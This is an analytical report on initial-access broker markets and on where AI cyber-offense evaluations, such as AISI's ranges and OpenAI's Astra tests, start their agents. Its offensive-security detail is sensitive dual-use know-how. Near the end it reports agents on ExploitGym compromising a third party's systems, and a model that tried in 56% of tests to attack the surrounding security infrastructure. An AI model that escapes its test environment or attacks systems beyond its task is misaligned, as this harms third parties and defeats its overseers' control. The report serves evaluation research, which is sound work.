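If all 530 threads listed a price, an average of $113,275 would put the total at about $60 million, of which RAMP's 208 threads would account for only $1.3 million. Rapid7 acknowledges that DarkForums, where both prices and claimed victim revenues were extremely high, had an outsized effect on the average. A few posts are enough to do this, since a single seller asking $10 million would raise the average across 530 threads by nearly $19,000, whether or not anyone paid.

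The comparison with the previous year is also unsound, because the earlier sample did not include DarkForums or RAMP. Among the forums in both samples, Exploit's average price rose to about six times its previous level, while BreachForums' fell by half. XSS had too few threads to compare.

Medians and price bands show what a buyer would typically see better than averages do. Cyberint reported an average price of $1,979 in 2023, but a median of $1,000. In 2024 the average rose slightly to $2,047, but the share of listings under $1,000 grew from 41% to 58%, so the median must have fallen below $1,000. The average rose because listings at $10,000 or more also became more common, going from 4% to 7%. Rapid7's late 2024 data fit this pattern, with an average just over $2,700 and 39% of sales between $500 and $1,000.

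The claim that brokers have moved to bigger victims has the same weakness. The average claimed revenue of victims in Rapid7's data rose from $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion, but DarkForums again influenced the figure. In Cyberint's 2024 data, the average was $1.28 billion, although 60.5% of victims had revenues between $5 million and $50 million. ZeroFox found that companies with revenues of at least $100 million fell from 38.1% of listings in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. The typical victim is a small or medium-sized company, probably with a small network.

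Several firms report that access has become cheaper since 2023, but their figures are so similar that they may come from the same data. ZeroFox reports that the average price of lower-tier access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to below $500 in the first quarter of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the average price of access fell from $1,427 to $439. According to The Record, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, cites the firm Darkweb IQ for a fall from about $1,400 to $439.

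Sources differ more in how they explain the falling prices than in the numbers they report. Flashpoint blames an oversupply of access created by automated AI tools. Darkweb IQ, quoted in The Record, calls the surplus "cheap but operationally constrained", which suggests that much of it is hard to use. ZeroFox thinks brokers are putting more effort into high-value access, which still costs about 2.5 times as much as the lower tier, though median prices have fallen for every type. An average that mixes the tiers could fall simply because more poor-quality logins came onto the market, even if good footholds got no cheaper.

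### Fewer listings in 2026

No published count from 2026 breaks down access types and privileges as Rapid7's late 2025 analysis did. Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found 124 listings across 20 underground sources in the second quarter, but that total includes exploits (ready-made methods of attacking software flaws) as well as access to particular companies. Seven of the posts mentioned Fortinet, which makes firewalls and VPN appliances, so sellers were still interested in these devices.

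For 2025, Group-IB, another security company, counted 263 offers of access to companies in Asia-Pacific (KBI.Media, 2026) and more than 200 in the Middle East and Africa (FF News, 2026). These totals help show where the victims are, but they are little help to a tester choosing which account to give an agent.

The number of public listings has also fallen. ZeroFox counted 620 in the first quarter of 2025 and about 370 in the first quarter of 2026. In the second half of 2025, ZeroFox counted 883 listings, while Rapid7 found 530 threads on five forums, so even a broad forum survey covers only part of the public trade. Brokers also moved sales off public forums during 2026, according to *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026), so the remaining posts are a less complete sample of what buyers can get.

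## How far listings show what buyers receive

Forum surveys count offers, which do not reliably lead to a foothold. The seller may be lying, the access may stop working before anyone pays, or nobody may buy it. Many attackers also get access without seeing a forum post. Court records and incident reports cover far fewer cases than the surveys, but they describe access that someone received.

### Between the post and the handover

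Sellers can lie about any part of a listing, and the surveys count offers without testing the access. Rapid7 points out that the victims' revenue figures come from brokers' online research and may be wrong. A buyer who knows the victim's name can look up its revenue, but can't check a password without using it. The risk of a false listing probably varies by forum, since registration is fairly open on DarkForums and by invitation only on RAMP.

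Some sellers honestly offer something less than access. The Record's *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies* describes a 2022 advertisement by a seller called r1z for access to 50 servers running Confluence, a program that companies use to share documents. The seller also claimed to have a list of more than 10,000 vulnerable Confluence servers. A buyer of such a list would still have to break into each server, and the owner might fix the flaw first. r1z had a good reputation, and the security firm Fortinet named the account as one of 24 credible threat actors that year.

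Sellers offer proof of access because buyers know that sellers lie. In 2021 Catalin Dragomir, a Romanian broker, sold access to a computer at an Oregon state agency. According to the Justice Department, he gave the prospective buyer samples of personal information from the machine. *Romanian Hacker Gets Nearly 5 Years in US Prison Over Network Intrusion* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he also logged in repeatedly to demonstrate his access. Such a demonstration proves that the access works that day, but not that it will still work the following week, and each extra login gives the victim another chance to notice the intrusion.

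Access can disappear within hours. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a broker that got into the same company twice. Mandiant calls the broker UNC6016, using "UNC" and a number for a group it hasn't linked to a known one. Both times, someone at the company ran a fake copy of legitimate software. After the first infection, UNC6016 passed the access to a group that stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still investigating that attack, UNC6016 got in again and passed the access to a different group. The company's security team, by then vigilant, removed the second group within two hours. Both groups received similar footholds at the same company, but the second faced much better defences.

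A survey counts a thread once whether the access goes to nobody, to one buyer or to several. Resale is hard to prove even after an attack. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform that connects business software. The security company ReliaQuest found that the intruders all got in the same way and planted web shells, but then used different tools, some far more sophisticated than the break-in. ReliaQuest considers this consistent with brokers selling the access to other operators. But the different tools may also mean that different groups broke in on their own. Mandiant found evidence that at least four groups probably exploited the flaw before SAP fixed it, and tracked six more that did so afterwards. Mandiant also saw one group send commands to web shells, but couldn't tell whether that group had installed them.

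If a listing omits the privilege level, a buyer may have to ask the seller or buy the access to find out. When a trusted seller posts only an invitation to get in touch, analysts can count the thread but can't tell from it what access is being sold.

False and expired offers make public listings look better than what buyers receive. Private sales by trusted brokers probably make the listings look worse, because a seller with regular customers can offer them the best access first. The sizes of these two errors are unknown, and they may not cancel out.

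### Two accounts on RAMP

Two accounts, Big-Bro and lacrim, posted 78.8% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analysed, or about 164 of 208. Those threads make up 31% of the 530 from all five forums. All other RAMP accounts together posted about 44 threads, fewer than the 53 on Exploit.

The habits of these two sellers therefore look like features of the market. If one always states the privilege level and the other rarely does, that alone changes how common each level appears. A percentage based on 208 threads would normally be fairly stable between periods, but this one could change sharply if either seller stopped posting.

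Access threads on BreachForums fell by about 52% from 2024 to 2025. Rapid7 attributes the drop to the loss of dominant sellers such as IntelBroker, whom US prosecutors have charged. Because a few departures can affect listings this much, the drop is weak evidence of how many companies' networks were open to intruders.

An account called BigBro posted most of the Fortinet offers on DarkForums, and Rapid7 thinks the same person probably runs the Big-Bro account on RAMP, where the offers are for other types of access. If so, part of the contrast between a firewall-access forum and a Windows-access forum comes from one broker's choice of where to sell each type.

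If Big-Bro and lacrim really sell as much as they advertise, many buyers receive their access, and a tester who wants to copy a common purchase should give their posts full weight. But the counts are a poor guide to what brokers in general have, because posts by two people are closer to two observations than to 164. A better survey would report how many sellers offered each kind of access, as well as how many threads did.

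### What buyers received in four court cases

The most detailed record of a sale comes from an FBI operation. In January 2026, Feras Albashiti, the Jordanian behind the r1z account, pleaded guilty to fraud. The Justice Department's *Jordanian Man Admits Selling Unauthorized Access to Computer Networks of 50 Companies* (2026) dates the sale to 19 May 2023 and reports at least 50 victims. The buyer was an undercover agent. According to The Record, the agent paid $5,000 for access to all the networks, or about $100 per network.

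For this money, Albashiti sent IP addresses, usernames and instructions for getting past the firewalls, according to Briefly's *Broker who sold malware to the FBI set for sentencing*. The charging document, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Feras Khalil Ahmad Albashiti*, calls the goods "login credentials", while The Record describes access through two firewall exploits. These descriptions are compatible, but a survey might classify the same sale as firewall access, VPN access or stolen passwords, depending on the seller's wording. The sale would also count as one offer, although it covered at least 50 networks.

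Other parts of a strong foothold cost extra. The FBI agent later paid $15,000 for a program that disables EDR, three times the price of the 50 networks, and the FBI watched it work on one of its own servers. CyberScoop's *Jordanian national pleads guilty after unknowingly selling FBI agent access* reports that the agent also bought malware for raising a user's privileges and a modified version of a commercial hacking tool. In terms of the access profile, the $5,000 bought some network reach and credentials, but tools, a way around the defences and higher privileges had to be bought separately.

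Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker, worked more closely with his buyers. He worked with the Yanluowang ransomware group and others in 2021 and 2022. A US court has sentenced him to 81 months in prison. Cyber Daily's *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court* (2025) says he supplied access and credentials for $1,000 up front and a share of any ransom. Briefly's *Russian broker pleads guilty to assisting US cyberattacks* reports that the access used employees' credentials.

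That price would look ordinary in a listing, but it was only the first payment. Prosecutors identified seven US businesses among the targets, and CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison* reports that two victims paid $1.5 million between them. A broker who gets a share of such payments can earn far more than the asking price. Unlike a stranger selling for a flat fee, he also has a reason to deliver access that works and to help if it fails.

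Dragomir's sale in Oregon shows how hard it is to determine which privileges a broker sold, even after a conviction. He advertised the access on a criminal forum, according to The Record, and sold it for $3,000 in Bitcoin. Paganini describes it as administrator access to a state emergency management network. The Justice Department describes access to a computer on that network, and StateScoop's *Access broker behind Oregon state government network intrusion sentenced to 4+ years* refers to stolen credentials. All three descriptions would be accurate if Dragomir sold a local administrator's password for one machine. A reader who saw only "admin access to a network" could easily take that to mean a domain administrator's account.

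A fourth case gives the buyer's side. An indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia (2021) alleges that Robert Purbeck, of Idaho, bought a username and password for one organisation's server on a criminal marketplace on 23 June 2017. According to the indictment, the login still worked two days later, when he used it to get into the organisation's computers and steal records on more than 43,000 people. An attacker who wants only the data on one server may never need control of the domain.

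Counts of forum threads also leave out marketplaces like this one. In 2022 a US judge sentenced Glib Ivanov-Tolpintsev, a Ukrainian, to four years in prison for his part in a similar business. The site he used sold usernames and passwords for servers around the world, according to the IRS's *Cybercriminal sentenced for decrypting the credentials of thousands of computers* (2022).

All four sales included logins, and none of the descriptions clearly indicates a domain administrator's account. Four cases from 2017 to 2023 are too few to estimate how often brokers sell such accounts, and they aren't a random sample, because prosecutors only bring cases against people they can identify and arrest. Still, the cases suggest that a buyer ordinarily gets an address, a login and perhaps some instructions, and has to find out what the account can do.

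### Intruders who start with elevated privileges

ReliaQuest found that attackers entered with elevated privileges in 47% of its customers' incidents in 2025, a higher share than the public listings suggest. In Rapid7's late 2025 data, 150 labels were for domain or local administrator access, so at most 28% of the 530 threads can have advertised either.

But ReliaQuest's figure covers intrusions of every kind, whether or not anyone bought the access. Attackers who choose a target can also choose whose account to take, while a broker who infects whoever downloads a fake program cannot. About a quarter of the incidents involved social engineering, in which the attacker deceives a person into giving access. In one, members of the group Scattered Spider called a company's help desk, pretended to be its chief financial officer, and passed the identity checks with personal details they had collected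 in advance. In another, attackers who had gained high privileges in this way went from entry to full control in four minutes.

The terms also differ, because "elevated" normally includes any account with more rights than an ordinary user's, from an administrator of one machine or cloud service up to a domain administrator. When a broker is involved, the privileges at entry are the broker's. The buyer could receive better access if the broker raised the privileges before selling, or worse access if the broker kept the best account and sold another.

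An evaluator therefore can't cite the 47% as the share of buyers who start with administrator rights. The figure does support giving an agent those rights in a test meant to represent attackers in general, including those who trick a help desk, but a test meant to represent a broker's customer needs evidence about sales.

### Hand-offs without a listing

Incident investigators can also see when one group of attackers takes over from another. Mandiant uses the term "prior compromise" when a group enters through a foothold that another group established. In 2025 this was the most common confirmed way into the networks of ransomware victims that Mandiant investigated, at 30% of cases, up from 15% a year earlier. Exploits of software flaws came next at 27%, followed by password guessing at 20%.

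Mandiant's 30% figure mostly reflects malware distribution, not forum sales, so it does not estimate how many ransomware attacks begin with a listing. It includes partnerships that never involved a listing, and it probably leaves out many plain sales of passwords. When the first sign of an intrusion is a login with a purchased password, Mandiant's definitions would normally place the case under stolen credentials, which accounted for another 10% of ransomware cases.

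Mandiant describes three ways access changes hands. The classic one is a forum sale, in which the buyer gets addresses, credentials or a backdoor. In the second, a ransomware group advertises for access. It lists the countries and company revenues it wants, sometimes excludes sectors such as healthcare, and typically offers 20% to 50% of the profits. The third is a standing partnership, whose terms outsiders seldom know. Only forum sales produce the listings that Rapid7 and Cyberint count.

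The timing suggests a move away from the classic arrangement. In 2022 the median time between the first group's arrival and the second group's was more than eight hours. By 2025 it had fallen to 22 seconds, which is too short to advertise a network, agree a price and deliver the access. The delay is often this short because the first group's system automatically installs the second group's malware. Some groups sell this as a service before they have infected anyone. For example, a group that Mandiant calls UNC5774 appears to have paid another, UNC5518, to distribute its malware. UNC5518 tricked visitors to hacked websites into running its downloader.

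The 22-second median measures the time to the second group's first activity of any kind, including the automatic arrival of its malware, so a person may not use the access until much later. Because the figure is a median, up to half of the hand-offs could have taken much longer. It covers only incidents in which one group specialised in getting in and another carried out the rest of the attack. These made up 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, compared with 4% in 2022. The median could have fallen because a larger share of deliveries were automated, even if forum sales took as long as before.

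In one 2025 case, an employee's browser opened a hacked website, which led to an infection with FAKEUPDATES, a program that downloads other malware. The group behind it, UNC1543, distributes it opportunistically and has supplied several other groups. The hand-off came about 70 minutes later, when FAKEUPDATES installed VIPERTUNNEL, a program that relays network traffic and that Mandiant associates with the ransomware group UNC2165. About 45 minutes after that, people from UNC2165 began using the tunnel to explore the network.

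UNC2165 then extracted credentials, moved to other machines, stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. Mandiant says the group, which overlaps with the sanctioned Russian gang Evil Corp, gets its access almost exclusively from UNC1543. A company attacked this way may never appear in a forum post, even though one criminal group broke in and another used the access. Kutscher (2026) says in Google's announcement of the findings, *M-Trends 2026*, that groups receiving access from others can start operations the moment they first interact with the network.

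The foothold UNC2165 received differs from a typical VPN login in nearly every part of the access profile. In the table, the entries for the VPN login describe a common case, and some entries for the hand-off are inferences from how such malware works.

| Item | Employee's VPN login, bought from a broker | UNC1543's hand-off to UNC2165 |
|---|---|---|
| Network reach | Whatever the VPN opens to that account | Whatever the infected computer can reach |
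| Code execution | None on the company's machines | One computer inside the company, probably with the rights of the person using it |
| Credentials | A username and password | No password supplied; the attackers extracted credentials later |
| Tools | The buyer's own, on the buyer's computer | A tunnelling program already installed, and the attackers' own tools working through it |
| Defences | Possibly a second login step, and EDR on the machines contacted | Any security software on the infected computer, which had not stopped the malware |
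| Knowledge | The company's identity and the address of the VPN | Little beyond what the malware reports |
| Duration and sharing | Until the company changes the password; the seller may keep a copy | Until someone removes the malware; UNC1543's downloader may remain too |

If the employee is signed in to a Windows domain, a program the attacker runs in that session can usually open the shared files and services that the employee can. The attacker can then act much like a domain user without knowing the password, although the access may stop when the employee signs out.

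The nearest equivalent to UNC2165's tunnel in the forum counts is a domain user's RDP session. The main difference is that the buyer of such a session still has to get tools past the machine's security software, whereas the tunnel was already running when the group arrived. Among TrustedSec's scenarios, the closest is the one that starts on a working employee's computer. An evaluator who relied only on the listings would have no reason to include a starting position like UNC2165's, because the surveys have no category for it.

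## Where institute and company evaluations start the agent

A test designer could give an agent a foothold like UNC2165's tunnel. Designers build the network and decide what the agent gets, so they can fill in every part of an access profile. But they don't always publish those details, and sometimes the agent gets more than they intended.

Starting position matters less in capture-the-flag challenges, the simpler tests that came before cyber ranges. In these, the agent attacks a vulnerable server to find a hidden string of text, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early work, Ghanem (2025) describes the typical challenge as a handful of containers (small isolated systems that share one computer) on a flat network, where each container can see all the others. Such a network has no real inside or outside, and one quick scan gives the agent a good idea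 of everything it could attack. When firewalls divide a network, starting the agent in a different part can remove a lot of the work.

AISI moved to ranges to get that structure, along with Windows machines, false leads and monitoring that an agent would have to avoid. When an audience member asked about getting users to give up their credentials, Ghanem replied that AISI's ranges assumed an attacker who had just gained initial access. He said there were many ways to get in and that AISI wanted to know whether an agent could then find its way around the network and gain further access. He added that AISI didn't test whether an agent already inside could get further by exploiting the network's users.

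Ghanem's reasoning is close to SpecterOps's argument for assumed breach, but it doesn't settle which foothold the agent should get.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An attack on The Last Ones takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI describes both as small enterprise networks, but its posts on these results don't give the number of steps in Cooling Tower.

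In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Because the failed runs ended, on average, a little past the halfway point, skipping only the first few steps would probably not have let many of them finish. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

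The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, but if AISI kept the starting position the same, a generous start can't explain why one version did better than the other. A generous start is a problem only when someone applies the success rate to a real company's network.

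The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had got stuck on the range's IT sections, so AISI cautioned that its failure didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A tester could measure that ability by starting the agent next to the industrial controls. The starting position therefore affects which skill a test measures, as well as how hard it is.

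AISI's posts give only part of the access profile for these two ranges. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access and explicitly directed it to attack. On The Last Ones, the agent also had the tools of Kali Linux. Defences are the clearest part of the profile. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, so there was no risk that someone would change a password partway through. Access lasted until the agent had used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

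It is less clear what the agent knew about the network. The 32 steps of The Last Ones begin with reconnaissance, so the agent presumably didn't have a map. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the evaluators told the agent whether it had completed the task but gave it no signals of partial progress. That feedback is unlikely to be a large advantage, because an intruder would usually know whether they had taken over a network.

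AISI's April and May posts both treat initial access as already gained, but neither specifies whether the agent had an account, which is the most important gap in their descriptions. The agent could have started on an attack machine that could only send traffic to the company's servers, or on one with an employee's password. Only the second could read the company's directory straight away. AISI refers readers to a separate paper for more detail on the ranges, and anyone who wants to reproduce the starting position can start there.

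### Zero Energy

Much more has been published about AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself when the designers have planted none.

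In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports, drawing on AISI's technical report, that the agent started on a Kali Linux virtual machine with network access and no domain credentials. AISI told the agent only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research domain by recovering the NT hash of the built-in Administrator account's password. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores, and an attacker can often use it to log in instead of the password.

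The company's network has three Active Directory forests: corporate, management and R&D. Administrators in one forest don't automatically have rights in another. A domain administrator's account in the corporate forest would therefore have been a strong starting position, but it might not have been enough to complete the task.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes AISI's tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed this.

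The agent had Kali's tools but no internet access, so it couldn't download others or look up published attacks. The two Astra models built or repaired tools as they went. They also designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, and combined what they learned across systems. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The software supplied at the start probably matters less for models that can write their own tools than it did for earlier models.

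### The router error

AISI intended a harder start, in which the agent would have to compromise the company's external hosts, the machines it could reach from outside, and work inward from there. But the range's router was misconfigured. A router should normally reject a message that arrives from outside with an inside address listed as its sender. On Zero Energy, the misconfiguration let the agent forge connections that seemed to come from within the range and use them to reach protected internal services and the domain controllers directly from its Kali machine. The agent still had no login. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models effectively began from a position of assumed compromise.

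The error gave the agent more network reach than planned but didn't change the rest of its access. The agent still had no account and couldn't run programs on any of the company's machines. The closest match among TrustedSec's scenarios is again the hidden device on the internal network. This is a weaker foothold than most people would picture on reading "assumed compromise", because an intruder who has compromised a machine can usually run commands on it.

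An evaluator that makes an error like this should record both the intended reach and the actual reach, as AISI in effect did by disclosing the error. A profile leaves out anything the attacker still has to find, and AISI didn't tell the agent about the router, so the agent had to discover that forged connections worked. On a strict reading, it started outside the network, and the router was one more weakness to exploit. Real companies misconfigure routers too. But AISI wanted to measure performance against a carefully secured network, and this weakness was a mistake in the test setup.

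The error could only help the agent, because the agent could still attack the external hosts. It is harder to tell how much the error helped. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and failed every time, so the access alone didn't make the range easy. The Astra models succeeded every time, but this doesn't show that they could have broken in through the external hosts.

AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. It will test them separately to distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards. The outside start should be more informative for the Astra models. They already succeed every time from a position close to a foothold, so a better foothold could make them faster but couldn't raise their success rate.

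### What Zero Energy defends against

Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in its defences, which include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. No security team watched the alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI therefore tested whether the models could get past automated controls, but not whether they could avoid detection by a team looking for them.

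AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. These protections rely on virtualisation and didn't work well inside the range's virtual machines. Ghanem had described running many virtual machines on one physical server as the way to include Windows and realistic firewalls in AISI's ranges. If Zero Energy follows that design, the technique that made its network realistic also led AISI to turn off these protections. Stealing credentials from a machine's memory was probably easier without Credential Guard.

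The software was also slightly out of date. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on systems that had only the security updates from before September, so flaws fixed in September or October could still have been open. The agent's advantage was smaller because it had no internet access and couldn't read about the fixes.

The network was smaller than most corporate networks and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services and no real employees for the agent to deceive. Thesis9 points out that this gave the agent fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

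The runs took long enough that a real intruder could lose access before finishing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the company that Mandiant saw attacked twice, the security team removed the second group of intruders within two hours. A team that quick would have stopped even the fastest run before its halfway point, if someone had noticed it.

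### A researcher's shell on a cloud platform

In another exercise, AISI started the agent with a legitimate user's access. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which AISI staff used several models to attack a staging version of the institute's own research platform, which runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The staging version is a separate copy for testing changes and held no real data. The assumed attacker had a shell on a developer's virtual machine, with an ordinary researcher's rights, and tried to escalate across permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

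Unlike the agent on Zero Energy, this agent could run commands on one of the organisation's own machines, and the system recognised it as a user. The nearest equivalent is TrustedSec's DevOps scenario, which starts from a developer's laptop and account. An ordinary researcher has a similar standing in the organisation to a "domain user", though that label is not quite right because AISI doesn't mention a Windows domain.

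The starting position largely determined what the exercise could find. One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to find it. An agent outside the platform would have had to become a user before trying the chain, so a test from outside might have missed the flaw.

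AISI also gave a coding agent the platform's private source code to review instead of access to the running system. This method produced more reports of serious flaws than any other, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice, and experienced engineers had to sort through them. The five-step chain came from the two methods that worked on the running system, one with an autonomous agent and one with a security researcher who approved each of the model's actions. At least in this exercise, an ordinary account on the live system was a better starting point than the source code.

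The defences were unusually realistic, because the staging version has the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't report that anyone cut the agent off in response, though in a real intrusion those alerts might have ended the attacker's access.

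AISI gives no success rate for the autonomous agent, probably because the staff were looking for flaws to fix and needed to find each one only once. Without one, the study is less useful for comparing models, but it does show that a tester can specify an employee-level start in a sentence and run an agent from there against working defences.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

Companies also test their own models before release, often on narrower tasks than taking over a network. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its system for grading dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

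The second criterion limits what the attacker knows at the start, but OpenAI sets no limit on network reach or credentials. OpenAI summarises the threshold as what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a model could meet it even if it started inside a network. This explains how AISI could conclude that the Zero Energy results support the rating even though the agent had more reach than intended.

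The tests in OpenAI's post involve individual products and known software flaws, not simulated company networks, but their starting positions still correspond to different stages of an attack. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a prepared HTML file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. An attacker using it would start with no access to the computer and only have to get someone to open the file. Brokers do this part of the break-in for their customers, and AISI's early ranges leave it out.

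In another assessment, Astra started with an unprivileged account on one computer and combined several flaws in its hardened operating system to gain root access. That is a weak foothold, similar to the local user accounts that had disappeared from Rapid7's listings by late 2025. But an attacker whose model can reliably raise its own privileges doesn't need to buy malware like the privilege-raising tool Albashiti sold to the FBI agent.

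In the ExploitBench benchmark, the model starts with a known vulnerability and must develop an attack for it. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination, the possibility that the model had learned about these flaws or their solutions in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Contamination is a hidden form of starting knowledge, because a tester may write "none" under knowledge when the model has read a description of the target in training.

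An agent's real network reach can also differ from what its evaluators intended, and the consequences can be worse than those of AISI's router error. OpenAI refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents working on a test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. To record network reach accurately, testers therefore have to check what the agent can actually connect to, since a capable agent may look for ways out that the designers overlooked.

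The version of the model, like the foothold, affects what a buyer could do. AISI switched the cyber safeguards off, but a criminal using the public version would face them. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around these safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users. The Zero Energy results best represent an attacker who has obtained such a version or found a way past the safeguards.

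### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of simulated attacks for testing AI models. The company says the set is already used to test some models. Irregular's staff turn each real incident they study into an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attacker could take and what each step requires, and then build a new environment around the tree. Some tests cover a single skill, others cover one branch of the tree, and the largest cover a whole campaign with several possible routes.

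Irregular doesn't state where the agent starts, and the starting position probably varies. In some scenarios the agent has to extract login credentials from recordings of simulated meetings. In others it can try to deceive simulated employees, whose wariness depends on their role. In both cases the agent evidently lacks some of the credentials it needs, so the test includes obtaining them, which could involve some of the work a broker normally does. But an outsider would rarely have a recording of a company's meeting, which suggests that the agent starts some scenarios with at least a little access. A test of one branch could also begin partway through an attack.

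Unlike AISI's ranges as Ghanem described them in 2025, Irregular's networks have simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does. The company doesn't specify whether these tools can lock the agent out or only make its work harder. It is also unclear which kinds of account the agent might hold. Irregular expects models to reason about trust relationships in Active Directory, but it builds its networks from containers, which Ghanem considered a poor way to host anything other than Linux.

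Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that future models can't learn them in training. This is a good reason to withhold the routes through each network, but a much weaker one for withholding the starting position, since a description such as "an ordinary employee's account on a monitored laptop" would give away very little. The company must already have recorded the starting positions, because its attack trees list what an attacker needs before each step, including the first.

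### The access profiles

"Unstated" again marks items that the posts and articles cited above don't mention. The cloud study row covers only the autonomous agent. The two OpenAI rows describe the position of someone using the finished attack, because OpenAI's post doesn't describe the environment where Astra developed it.

| Evaluation | Network reach | Code execution on the target's machines | Credentials | Tools | Defences | Knowledge | Duration |
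|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Access to the network; extent unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Kali Linux | No active defenders or defensive tools | Unstated; presumably no map | 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Access to the network; extent unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | No active defenders or defensive tools | Unstated | 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | Intended: external hosts. Actual: also internal services and domain controllers, through forged connections | None | None | Kali Linux, without internet access | Automated controls, including endpoint protection; no one responding | The objective only | Long enough for a median run of 42.6 hours |
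| AISI's cloud study | Unstated | A shell on a developer's virtual machine | An ordinary researcher's access | Unstated | The same detection systems as the real platform; no reported interruption | Unstated | Within a two-week exercise |
| OpenAI's browser assessment | A browser that opens the attacker's file | None | Unstated | The finished attack | A hardened browser with a sandbox | Unstated | Unstated |
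| OpenAI's operating-system assessment | Unstated | One machine, as an unprivileged user | An unprivileged user's rights | The finished attack | A hardened operating system | Unstated | Unstated |
| CyScenarioBench | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated; the agent must find some in certain scenarios | Unstated | Security controls and monitoring that responds to the attacker | Unstated | Unstated |

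## Where academic testbeds and live-network trials start the agent

AISI and the AI companies don't fully describe where their agents start. Academic researchers usually publish more, sometimes including the agent's full instructions, so a reader can fill in most of an access profile from their method sections. These details matter because several of the studies use "assumed breach" or "post-compromise" for quite different starts.

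### An attack machine without an account

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tests whether an agent can carry out an assumed-breach exercise without human help. The target is Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free, deliberately vulnerable network that new security testers train on. It has three Windows domains, five servers and simulated employee activity.

The agent worked from a Kali Linux machine on the same network as the servers. It had full control of that machine, but no account in any of the domains and no way to run programs on the servers. The researchers gave it the range of addresses to attack, a list of likely usernames and the year the fictional company set up its directory. They also stored the servers' addresses on the attack machine, as testers usually do. The agent had to find out which accounts existed, get into one of them and work out what that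 account could do.

The usernames stand in for what an attacker could learn about a company's staff from public sources. In GOAD they belong to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the model proposed passwords on the same theme. Real staff lists would seldom contain such a clue.

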